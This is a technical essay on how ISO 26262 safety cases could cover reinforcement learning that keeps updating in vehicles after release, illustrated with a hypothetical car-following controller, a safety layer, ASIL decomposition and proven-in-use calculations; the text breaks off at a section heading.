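# Safety cases for online reinforcement learning in road vehicles

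## Reinforcement learning in a vehicle and the meaning of "online"

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Car manufacturers and their suppliers build safety cases for driving functions whose malfunction could injure people, and usually assume that the design won't change after the responsible engineers approve it. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Most of this learning happens before a product ships, but it can also happen in the customer's car, which then no longer behaves exactly as it did when the engineers assessed it. How far a safety case can cover such a component depends on what changes, how often it changes, and which data the changes are based on.

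### States, actions and rewards

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a component keeps a car travelling at about 30 m/s (108 km/h) a suitable distance behind the car ahead on a motorway. Many times a minute, the component reads the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. Together these readings are the *state*. The component then requests an acceleration between -3 and +2 m/s², which is the *action*. At -3 m/s², a car needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop from 30 m/s, which is firm everyday braking rather than an emergency stop.

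After each action the software computes a *reward*, one number that rises with comfort, with good gap keeping and with low energy use. A simple version is

$$r_t = -w_1\, j_t^2 \;-\; w_2\,(g_t - g^*)^2 \;-\; w_3\, e_t$$

where $j_t$ is jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), $g_t$ the gap, $g^*$ the intended gap, $e_t$ the energy spent, and the $w$'s are weights that the engineers choose. Collisions appear nowhere in it. The gap term comes closest, and it penalises a gap ten metres too long exactly as much as a gap ten metres too short, which is one way for reward to rise while safety falls.

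The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of a policy as a mapping $\pi: S \to \mathrm{Dist}(A)$ from states to probability distributions over actions, so the same state can lead to different accelerations. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The *expected return* is the average return over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. Learning means searching for the policy that maximizes the expected return.

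For their example, a simulated delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues use a method with two neural networks. The "critic" estimates the return that will follow from a given action in a given state, and the "actor" is the policy itself. Suppose the car-following component brakes at 0.5 m/s² where it would previously have braked at 0.8, and the next half-minute scores better than the critic predicted. The algorithm raises the critic's estimate for gentle braking in similar states, then adjusts the actor's parameters to make gentle braking more likely. Over thousands of such updates, the vehicle develops a driving style that nobody specified.

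Reinforcement learning requires *exploration*. A policy that always requested the acceleration with the highest estimated value would produce no data about the alternatives, so the algorithm deliberately mixes in other actions. A bad choice in a simulator wastes some computing time, but on a motorway it can endanger the passengers and the people in the car behind. Imrie and colleagues identify the cost and risk of real-world experimentation as a major limit on reinforcement learning in physical systems and a reason developers train in simulation first.

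### A limit on average cost

One way to put safety into the problem is to fold it into the reward. Imrie and colleagues do this for their delivery vehicle: each time step inside a hazardous zone costs 0.1 and hitting the obstacle costs 10. The weakness is that a policy can buy its way out, since enough progress towards the destination outweighs a few penalties. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two accounts separate. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for a problem made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) Next to the reward there is now a cost $c_t$, and the algorithm has to solve

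$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t .$$

For the car-following component, $C$ could be the number of seconds in a trip during which the car is closer to the one ahead than some minimum gap. No amount of comfort can now pay for a higher average than $d$. But the limit applies to the average only, and one line shows how little that fixes about any particular trip:

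$$P(C = M) = \tfrac{d}{M},\;\; P(C = 0) = 1 - \tfrac{d}{M} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathbb{E}[C] = d \;\text{ for every } M \ge d .$$

The harm done on the bad trip, $M$, can be arbitrarily large if bad trips are rare enough. Suppose the limit is an average of one second of following too closely per trip. A policy that follows too closely for 100 seconds on one trip in a hundred, and never on the other 99, meets that limit.

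The results for the delivery vehicle show the same thing. One of its safety requirements is that it spend no longer than 20 time steps in hazardous zones. The developers in the example ran 1,000 random trials, found an average of 15.94, and took the requirement as met, although many individual missions could have exceeded 20 with that average. A separate verification team then ran 500 random trials, which averaged 15.51, and another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle, which averaged 23.48. The policy was the same throughout, and only the mix of starting positions had changed. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its training and test plans.

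Imrie and colleagues mention other objectives that are closer to what a safety engineer wants, such as reducing the variance of the return or bounding the probability of a catastrophic failure. These still describe a population of trips. Learning in service adds a further problem, because the car drives with every policy produced during the search, and the constraint does not apply to any of them except the final one.

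### Frozen policy, fleet retraining, online learning

In the research literature, "online" often means only that the algorithm gathers its own data as it learns, whereas "offline" learning uses a fixed recording. By that definition, a program that never leaves a simulator can learn online. A safety case needs a narrower definition, in which *online reinforcement learning* changes the policy's parameters in the vehicle during normal driving. Two other arrangements also use reinforcement learning but change the parameters elsewhere.

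A *frozen policy* has parameters that do not change after release. Mirzarazi (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a simulator for highway driving, which involves decisions about speed and lane changes. If a manufacturer fixed the parameters of such an agent and shipped it, the agent would be a frozen policy. A frozen policy with a memory of past observations can still adapt its behavior, and may leave more room after ten minutes behind an erratic driver. Because its parameters stay the same, a tester who feeds in the same history tomorrow gets the same distribution of actions.

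In *fleet retraining*, the developer collects data from vehicles in use, trains a new policy centrally, and releases it to the fleet as a software update. The obvious example is a robotaxi policy that handles the complete driving task. The policy in each vehicle is frozen between updates, so the developer can test each new policy before anyone rides with it.

The car-following component belongs to the third arrangement, online learning. Its designers choose how fast its parameters can change. At the fast end, *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) describes a policy that first learns to imitate recorded human control inputs and then updates its parameters after every step. Performance improved in both a simulated racing game and a real line-tracking task.

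### What current vehicles are documented to use

Waymo and Tesla both document reinforcement learning, and both place it before release.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, gives the fuller account in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning trains the driving model in simulation. The outer loop starts with records of the fleet's real trips, in which an evaluation model flags poor driving. The developers then generate better alternatives as training data and test the result in simulation. Waymo installs the new version in its vehicles only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" through its safety framework. This process closely matches fleet retraining. Waymo (2026) puts the fleet's driverless mileage at nearly 200 million miles and its simulated mileage in the billions.

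Tesla's documents give less detail. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system in which the human remains responsible. The April 2026 release notes for version 14.3, which appear in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), list an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training the FSD neural network". The same line appears in the August notes for version 14.3.7, in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026). Reinforcement learning is therefore a stage of training, and customers receive the resulting network in a numbered version. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, adds that the company trains the system on an extensive set of driving scenarios, but the dashboard does not specify which vehicles recorded them. In the Netherlands, Tesla has to check any significant software update with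 the vehicle authority beforehand, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). A network that changed itself on every drive would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a prominent text from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, points the other way. It warns that the AI code in an automated vehicle "may substantially re-write itself" after certification and so invalidate the certificate. The passage names no vehicle that does this, and given the accounts from Waymo and Tesla, it reads better as a warning about a possible design than as a description of cars on sale. The industry's stated practice also leans towards freezing. When CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers, presented their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning*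 (2023) to a United Nations working group, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised it as good practice in development, testing, freezing and deployment. Still, two companies and a position paper do not represent the whole market, and a supplier whose cruise control tuned itself might see little reason to say so publicly.

Real vehicles have used online reinforcement learning on test sites. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) reports on an unmanned ground vehicle with lidar, cameras and radar. A human driver first recorded 24 demonstrations of steering round an obstacle, 12 on each side. The policy learned from these, then continued learning on the vehicle in two new tasks, one of which blocked a side that the demonstrations had used. A protective control layer stood between the policy and the wheels throughout. The experimenters froze the policy for the final test, on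 a cornering layout not used in training, so the test doesn't show how a policy that is still learning performs on an unfamiliar layout.

*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes tests on a full-size race car driven at the limit of its grip on an oval track. The adaptation ran in stages, each starting from simulated data and all earlier recordings from the real car, and failures became rarer from stage to stage. When the team tried the method with real-car data alone, control became erratic and they stopped the run early for safety. Unlike a motorway, a racetrack has no oncoming traffic and has a crew that can call a halt.

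### The example as a fleet

The constructed example needs a fleet because questions about evidence often depend on hours driven. Suppose that 1,000 cars carry the car-following component and that each drives with it switched on for 1.5 hours a day. The cars compute changes to the policy from their own driving. Every night the system merges these into a single change, which all the cars adopt the next morning. This is still online learning, because no engineering team prepares and releases a software version in between.

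Each version of the policy then accumulates 1,500 hours of driving, or about 162,000 km at 30 m/s, before the next one replaces it. These figures generously assume that 1,000 cars share one policy. If each car had its own, each version would accumulate only 1.5 hours and 162 km. However, a shared policy can suit a particular car's tyres or load only if they can be inferred from the state.

### Why anyone would want learning after release

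Cars that leave the factory identical later differ in load, tyres and wear. Load is the easiest of these to quantify. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the textbook equation for a following car, in which acceleration is the net force (drive or brake force minus resistance) divided by the mass, and sets the mass at 1,650 kg. With another 400 kg of passengers and luggage, the net force that slowed the car at 3 m/s² slows it at only 2.4 m/s², and the stopping distance from 30 m/s grows from 150 to about 186 metres. A lower-level brake controller normally corrects for much of this, though with some delay. Tyres matter much more on packed snow, where braking at 3 m/s² may exceed their grip, than on dry roads, where it is well within it. Wear acts more slowly, making brakes and actuators respond a little differently from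 the new parts on which the developers tuned the policy.

Fleet data do not remove the problem. *VertiAKD* (2026), a study of off-road vehicles, notes that its starting model reflects the vehicles in the training fleet and not the conditions that a new vehicle meets. The study refines the model's coefficients during driving, using the difference between predicted and observed motion. It does this with recursive least squares, a decades-old estimation technique that involves no reward or exploration. The paper behind the load example also tunes its controller without reinforcement learning. For tyres, load and wear, whose physics engineers can write down, the case for reinforcement learning is therefore weaker than the case for adaptation in general.

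The case for learning is stronger for drivers and traffic. Nobody has an equation for how closely a given person likes to follow the vehicle ahead, and Imrie and colleagues see the strength of reinforcement learning in settings where an explicit model is missing or hard to build. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites work on cruise control that learns an individual's following style, and on reinforcement learning for economical driving. Traffic also varies by place. A gap that other drivers leave alone on a quiet rural motorway may be repeatedly cut into on a city ring road, and ITF notes that automated vehicles need training data from the places where they operate. Waymo goes further and argues that no amount of simulation or supervised test driving can replace what its vehicles encounter when driving fully autonomously.

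However, Waymo gets that benefit from fleet retraining, with a test before each release. Learning in the car is faster, taking a day instead of a release cycle, and it fits the system to one particular car and driver. The shared daily update in the example keeps the speed but loses most of the individual fit.

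## How a safety case is structured under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Before the standard's first edition in 2011, carmakers had no formal duty to write a safety case. *ISO 26262 safety cases* (Palin, Ward and colleagues, 2011) describes the older safety case for a vehicle as implicit, consisting of compliance with extensive regulations and standards. Some other industries had adopted safety cases earlier, after serious accidents. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. Those industries already had safety standards, but often as prescriptive codes. An engineer can follow such a code without explaining why the result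 is safe, whereas a safety case requires that explanation.

### From the item to the safety goal

The work starts with an *item definition*, which describes one function of the vehicle and the systems that carry it out. In the car-following example, the item includes the learning component, the radar and camera that measure the gap, the controllers that turn an acceleration request into brake pressure or drive torque, and the driver's switch and display. The definition also has to state what the driver does. The example has two versions, one in which a driver watches the road and can brake at any time, and one in which nobody is watching.

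Next comes the *hazard analysis and risk assessment*. The analysts list the ways in which the function could misbehave and pair each with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone. Each pair is a *hazardous event*. As Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, explain, the analysts then rate three things:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
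- *Exposure* is how likely the driving situation is, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- *Controllability* runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines it as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time, and counts people outside the vehicle among them.

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). A rating of QM, below A, means that ordinary quality management is enough. If no rating is zero, the lookup table is equivalent to adding the three digits: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

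| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient braking at motorway speed, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Insufficient braking at motorway speed, no attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Unintended acceleration while manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians | S2 | E3 | C3 | B |

The first two rows are illustrative ratings for the car-following example, and a real team would have to justify each one. A crash at motorway speed can kill, and a car on a motorway spends much of its time behind other traffic. An attentive driver can normally intervene, but must first notice that the car isn't braking enough. The third row comes from an electric-vehicle case study in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013).

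The ratings describe the risk before any protection is applied. *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework* (Rivett, 2018) calls this the unmitigated risk. A good safety mechanism therefore satisfies the requirements that come with the hazardous event's ASIL but doesn't lower the ASIL itself.

A safety case under ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions. Part 2 excludes a system's nominal performance from the scope (ISO, 2018). If a radar fault hides the car ahead and the vehicle doesn't brake, that is clearly a malfunction. It is much less clear that anything has malfunctioned when every part works as designed but the policy has learned to brake too gently. Engineers treat that case as a functional insufficiency, which is covered by a companion standard, ISO 21448. A learning component may well be more likely to cause harm through a functional insufficiency than through a malfunction.

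For each hazardous event with an ASIL, the team writes a *safety goal*, the top-level requirement that must keep the risk reasonable. Birch and colleagues warn against simply negating the hazard, as in "the car shall not accelerate unintentionally". In their case study, the goal is that acceleration shall not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. A one-second error of that size adds 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) and carries the car 0.75 metres too far. They argue that a driver can still stop before reaching the pedestrian, so the remaining event is controllable. They add that engineers rarely write down such reasoning.

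With an attentive driver, a similar goal for the car-following function could be that braking shall not fall more than 1 m/s² short of the required deceleration for longer than one second. The required deceleration is capped at the function's limit of 3 m/s². A shortfall of 1 m/s² for one second leaves the car 1 m/s too fast and half a metre too close. Without a driver, the safety case would also have to justify the 3 m/s² limit, because the car ahead can brake much harder.

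### From the safety goal to the tests

Birch and colleagues distinguish four levels of claim in ISO 26262. Safety goals apply to the vehicle in its environment. Functional safety requirements cover what the vehicle's systems must do to meet those goals. Technical safety requirements apply to the electronic system that carries out these functions, and hardware and software requirements apply to its individual parts.

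In the electric vehicle, the functional safety concept is to detect torque errors and limit their effect. Two independent sensors measure the pedal position, and the controller compares its torque request with that position. The power inverter compares the electrical power it supplies with the controller's request. If any comparison reveals an error, the system limits the torque to a fixed value low enough to meet the safety goal.

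The car-following function could use a *safety layer*, a fixed component between the policy and the brakes that checks each requested action and replaces unsafe ones. If the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed, the deceleration needed to avoid coming closer than a minimum gap is

$$a_{\text{need}} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(g - g_{\min})}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $g$ the present gap and $g_{\min}$ the minimum gap. Suppose that a lorry at 22 m/s pulls out 26 metres ahead of the car, which is doing 30 m/s, and that the minimum gap is 10 metres. The car needs to brake at 64/32 = 2 m/s². If the policy requests only 0.5, the shortfall is 1.5 m/s² and the safety layer has to raise the request within a second. A real layer would also have to allow for a lorry that brakes.

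At the technical level, engineers turn this into requirements on electronics. The layer might have to repeat its calculation every 20 milliseconds and reject any gap reading older than 100 milliseconds. The teams then test each requirement. The methods that Birch and colleagues list include requirements-based tests, which check the specified behaviour directly, and fault injection, in which testers corrupt a signal or memory cell and watch the response. In a back-to-back test, they feed the same inputs to a model and to the finished implementation and compare the outputs.

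The ASIL affects how much of this a team must do. The standard's tables rate each method for each ASIL as "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended), or "o" (no recommendation for or against). A team may use a different method if it explains why that method meets the requirement.

### What the safety case contains

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defines a safety case as an argument that the item's safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development shows they are met. The evidence consists of *work products*, the documented results of each step: the hazard analysis, the safety goals, the functional and technical safety concepts, the safety analyses and the test reports. Completeness is harder to show, because a team can pass every test and still have overlooked a hazard.

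*Safety Case Standards and Experience*, a posting on a mailing list for safety engineers, says the definitions in that edition are binding, so a group that produces no argument does not conform. Another passage in the edition mentions only progressively compiling the work products, which could suggest that compiling them is enough, but the posting rejects that reading.

ISO 26262 allows some judgement about compliance. To claim it, a team must meet each requirement, show through planned tailoring that the requirement doesn't apply, or give a rationale for non-compliance that has passed evaluation.

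Birch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claim in the argument. A *product claim* is about how the vehicle behaves, such as that the safety layer increases braking in time when a lorry pulls out. A *process claim* is about how the vehicle was developed, such as that competent engineers wrote the layer's software, used qualified tools and reviewed the code as its ASIL requires. Process claims support confidence in the product evidence but don't replace it, because a competent team can still choose the wrong minimum gap.

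The distinction matters more once a component learns in service. Process evidence can cover how engineers developed the learning algorithm and the safety layer. But no engineer designed or reviewed the policies that the fleet later learns and adopts, so process evidence about them is at best indirect.

Rivett points out that the argument required by ISO 26262 addresses software and electronic hardware but not mechanical parts, which can also have safety requirements. Worn brake pads could make a car-following function fail even if its electronics met every requirement.

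### Independent assessment and release

People other than the developers check the work in several ways. In a *confirmation review*, they examine whether a work product gives convincing evidence of its contribution to functional safety. In a *functional safety audit*, they examine the processes, and in a *functional safety assessment*, they judge the safety that the item achieves. The required independence varies, and according to Warg and colleagues, the argument that the safety goals are complete and consistent needs a review at the highest level of independence in the standard, because all later work depends on it.

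Part 2 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) covers the safety case, the reviews, the audit and the assessment in that order, then release for production. The assessor does not have to wait until the other steps are finished. Birch and colleagues recommend assessing the argument in stages, starting with the reasons for the safety goals before anyone has designed the electronics. In early assessments under the standard, by contrast, assessors often searched through documents and interviewed engineers at length to reconstruct reasoning that the engineers had not written down.

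The assessor judges a particular version of the design. ISO uses the term *baseline* for an approved set of work products or parts that is under configuration management and serves as the starting point for controlled changes. A fleet that adopts a new policy every morning is hard to fit into this process. Developers must either treat each new policy as a change to the baseline, and do all the checking that a change requires, or construct the argument so that it doesn't depend on which policy is in use.

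### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the conceptual basis to work in the 1990s at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, which drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument. One of the notations from that period is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. Claims (GSN's "goals") appear in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence ("solutions") in circles, with arrows to show which element supports which. A much simplified argument for the car-following function with an attentive driver could go like this:

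- Claim 1: The safety layer keeps the function within its safety goal for braking.
- Context: Motorways at up to 130 km/h, with an attentive driver.
- Assumption: The brakes and tyres can deliver 3 m/s² whenever the layer requests it.
- Strategy: Argue separately about the measured gap and about the layer's response to it.
- Claim 1.1: The layer detects a wrong or missing gap reading within 0.2 seconds and warns the driver.
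- Evidence for 1.1: A report of fault-injection tests on the radar and camera signals.
- Claim 1.2: Given a correct gap, the layer raises the braking to the needed level within 0.5 seconds.
- Evidence for 1.2: Results of requirements-based tests and an analysis of the longest possible computing time.

A reviewer can now challenge individual elements. For example, the assumption may not hold on packed snow. The team could add a claim about detecting low grip, or it could exclude snow from the context, but it would then have to show that the function switches itself off in snow. The reviewer can also challenge the strategy, because correct measurement and a correct response are not enough if the brake controller loses the layer's message.

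This argument does not mention the policy, and it remains valid after the nightly update if both lower claims hold whatever the policy requests. If the team had instead supported claim 1 with 10,000 simulated cut-ins, all run with the 3 March policy, the diagram would look the same on 4 March, but the evidence for claim 1 would come from a policy no longer used in any car.

### Assurance 2.0 and recorded doubts

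*Claims-arguments-evidence* is the other widely used notation, and its content is much the same. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a test result or analysis, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* builds on this notation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes its main additions.

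Every argument step must be one of five types. *Concretion* makes an abstract claim specific, as when "brakes enough" becomes a limit in m/s². *Substitution* replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, *decomposition* splits it into parts, *calculation* supports it with numbers, and *evidence incorporation* connects it to a test or analysis. A *side claim* justifies the step. In the example above, the side claim for the decomposition would be that measurement and response together cover every way the layer can fail. This is false because neither covers the lost message to the brake controller.

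The other addition is the *defeater*, a recorded doubt about some part of the argument. A defeater for claim 1.1 might be that heavy spray behind a lorry could mislead the radar and the camera in the same way. The team must answer the doubt, for instance with tests in spray, or explicitly accept what remains as residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. That standard is hard to meet for any argument that relies on the current policy's behaviour, because a learning fleet produces new information about that behaviour every day.

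Defeaters also take effort, and a team can still choose ones that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the remaining weaknesses of Assurance 2.0.

### Splitting an ASIL between the policy and the safety layer

In the version without an attentive driver, insufficient braking is rated ASIL D. A neural network that keeps changing looks almost impossible to develop to that level, but *ASIL decomposition* can remove the need to do so. The developers assign redundant safety requirements to two sufficiently independent elements that serve the same safety goal, and may then develop one or both to a lower ASIL.

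ISO 26262 permits ASIL D to be split into C(D) and A(D), B(D) and B(D), or D(D) and QM(D). The level outside the brackets is the one the element's developers must meet, and the level inside is that of the original safety goal. The obvious choice here is D(D) for the safety layer and QM(D) for the policy. The layer must then meet the safety goal without help from the policy, and the policy's developers can concentrate on comfort and energy.

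Decomposition saves less work than it seems to. ISO notes that the confirmation measures (the reviews, audit and assessment) stay at the integrity level of the safety goal. Decomposition also doesn't apply to the requirements on random hardware failures. It is valid only if the decomposed elements are independent, and two sorts of failure can destroy that independence.

In a *common cause failure*, a single event disables both elements. If the policy and the safety layer rely on the same radar and it misses the lorry, the policy requests no braking and the layer does not intervene. Comparing two sensors detects only some of these failures. ISO gives the example of two temperature sensors that raise an alarm when their readings differ by 5 °C or more, and a shared fault that causes similar errors in both would not trigger it. For the car-following function, a radar and a camera are less likely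 to fail in the same way than two identical radars, although the spray behind a lorry can affect both.

In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one element causes another to fail. *Freedom from interference* is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. Online learning can cause such a failure in a way that a frozen policy cannot. If the policy and the layer share a processor, a learning update that takes longer than usual may make the layer miss its deadline just as a lorry pulls out. The engineers can reserve processor time for the layer, prevent the learning software from writing to its memory, or give it a separate processor. These are ordinary measures for software of mixed ASILs, and they don't require anyone to understand what the policy has learned.

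### Criticisms of safety cases, and the replies

Critics often complain that teams write the argument after the fact, to defend a design that nobody intends to change. Chen and colleagues confirm that engineers have traditionally built safety cases by hand, often as a final step, and that some use GSN to document decisions already made. Habli and colleagues reject the claim that safety cases *only ever* appear at the end, pointing out that the early methods called for developing the case alongside the system. These accounts can both be right, since engineers may not follow the methods. Habli and colleagues take more seriously a related objection from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. The usual remedies are defeaters and independent assessors, but neither removes the incentive to finish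 the project.

Some practitioners support the charge that engineers mistake conformance for safety. Birch and colleagues, most of whom worked for carmakers, suppliers or engineering consultancies, found that many documented safety cases still focused on process. In extreme cases, long documents did little more than restate the standard. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe the underlying problem as a large inductive gap between following a process and the integrity of the resulting software. Like Birch and colleagues, they recommend an explicit argument about the product.

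Other researchers argue for replacing safety cases with detailed, prescriptive standards for each field, which Habli and colleagues consider a credible alternative. They also concede that the evidence for the benefits of safety cases is poor, resting largely on literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects. The effort involved is easier to see. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents. However, prescriptive standards for online learning would be hard to write, because somebody must first know which design rules make an online-learning component safe. The industry has had little chance to learn this because it mostly freezes its policies.

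Warg and colleagues, several of them from vehicle companies, argue that the hazard analysis suits automated driving poorly for four reasons. The number of relevant situations is practically unlimited, so nobody can show that a list of them is complete. How often a vehicle meets a given situation depends on its own earlier decisions. Whether a fault is dangerous depends on how the vehicle drives. And frequencies that analysts treat as universal, such as how often vehicles encounter snow, vary with place and season.

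For example, a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt is a hazard for a human driver who expects full braking. An automated system that detects the fault can slow down and leave more room. If its designers have also set it to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it should very rarely need to brake harder than 4 m/s².

The same reasoning can count against a system that learns, because a change in its policy can increase exposure even when traffic stays the same. Suppose the car is again closing at 8 m/s on the lorry travelling at 22 m/s. If the car starts braking from 50 metres away, it needs to brake at 0.8 m/s² to preserve the minimum gap. If the policy has learned to wait until the gap is 30 metres, the car needs 1.6 m/s². Situations that demand firm braking are then more common, so an E2 rating given to such a situation last year may now be too low. The illustrative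 rating of E4 is already the maximum, but the ratings of rarer events in the same analysis could rise. This applies even with an attentive driver, because the policy still chooses the gap.

In place of the standard's fixed risk criteria, Warg and colleagues propose a *quantitative risk norm*. The developers define classes of consequence, from frightening another driver to killing someone, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then sort every conceivable incident into exactly one type, such as collisions with a pedestrian above or below 10 km/h. For every consequence class $j$, the contributions of all incident types $k$ must stay within the limit:

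$$\sum_k f_{j,k} < f_j^{\text{acceptable}}$$

Each incident type yields one safety goal, and the set is complete by construction. The goals also stay the same when the driving style changes, which suits a learning component. But Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity moves into the functional safety concept, and they leave open which incident frequencies society should accept. The developers would also have to show that a policy keeps serious incidents below a very low rate, even though it drives for a single day and the whole fleet gathers only 1,500 hours of experience with it.

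## Evidence from conformance to road-vehicle standards and regulations

Manufacturers of fixed designs also have trouble demonstrating a very low rate of serious incidents from driving data alone. They rely partly on conformance to standards, which bases some of the confidence on how the engineers worked rather than on the distance driven. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) takes up the safety researcher Philip Koopman's Bayesian account of this, in which rigorous engineering gives people a strong prior belief that a system is safe, and evidence from verification and validation then confirms or refutes that belief.

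That prior belief applies only to the baseline design that the assessor examined, and a nightly update replaces part of that design. The value of conformance for a learning component therefore depends largely on how each standard treats changes to an assessed design.

### Changes under ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires *configuration management*, which means that the team can identify every approved work product and software version and recreate it later. A learning fleet can identify and store its versions, even though daily updates would produce 365 a year for one shared policy and 365,000 for 1,000 separately learning cars. To recreate a policy by repeating its training, the team would need each day's driving data, the order in which the algorithm processed it and the random numbers the algorithm used. Saving a copy of the parameters every night makes this unnecessary. After a crash,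 investigators could use the copy to load the exact policy that was driving and replay the last minute, but having the copy does not prevent crashes.

*Change management* is harder to satisfy. Somebody requests a change and gives a reason, the team analyses its impact on safety and on the existing work products, and an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The team then implements, verifies and documents the change. In the fleet, the request would consist of thousands of numbers, each slightly different from the previous day's, and the reason would always be that the algorithm expects more reward. No engineer could determine the change's impact from such a list. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes a related difficulty called instability. Training can end in any of several optima that differ greatly in structure even when they behave alike, so developers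 struggle to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

A team could instead carry out a single impact analysis in advance, covering every change that learning can make. The analysis would have to show that the safety goal holds for any parameter values, which is conceivable if the safety layer meets the goal on its own. The approved design would then be "this layer with an arbitrary policy", and learning would not change that design. ISO 26262 does not describe this approach, so an assessor might reject it as an interpretation of the standard. The approach also fails if another work product depends on the policy, as the exposure ratings in the hazard analysis can.

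Learned parameters seem to fit better under *calibration data*. Part 6 uses the term for parameter values that engineers apply after they have built the software, such as an engine's idle speed. The team specifies each value's valid range and its dependence on other values, verifies the values, and protects them against unintended changes with measures such as plausibility checks, redundant storage and error-detecting codes. Values that change in use also have a precedent, since engine controllers have long adjusted the fuel quantity, within fixed limits, in response to the oxygen sensor.

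However, a limit on a fuel correction limits what the engine does because the correction has a physical meaning, which a neural network weight lacks. If the network's last layer takes a weighted sum of 100 inputs between -1 and 1, a drift of only 0.02 in every weight can shift the requested acceleration by 2 m/s². The protective measures also suit learned weights poorly. An error-detecting code computed at release would flag every learned update as corruption. The learning software would have to compute a new code after each update, and that code would detect a faulty memory cell but not a harmful update.

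### Proven-in-use credit

ISO 26262 also gives credit for experience. In a *proven-in-use argument*, a team reuses a component without repeating some of the development work because the same component, in the same or very similar conditions, has a good record in the field. The record has to show that observable incidents, meaning reported failures that could have violated a safety goal, are rarer than a limit $\lambda$. For ASIL D the limit is one in a billion hours. The required confidence is 70%. If no incident occurs in $T$ hours, then

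$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.3 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; T \ge \frac{1.2}{\lambda}.$$

| ASIL | Limit per hour | Hours needed without an incident | Time for the fleet of 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 22 years |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 219 years |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | about 2,200 years |

If a fleet replaces its policy every day, each policy would have to run on 80 million cars to reach the ASIL C figure. The team could add up the hours of successive policies only if the differences between them did not affect safety, which is what it set out to show.

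The safety layer is a better candidate because it stays the same when the policy changes. A million cars with the same layer would log 120 million hours in 80 days. But if the policies hardly ever brake too late, the layer does not intervene in most of those hours, so they provide little evidence of whether it intervenes correctly. The credit also assumes that the layer's conditions of use stay much the same, and a later policy that relied on the layer every few minutes would change them.

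### Which software methods still apply

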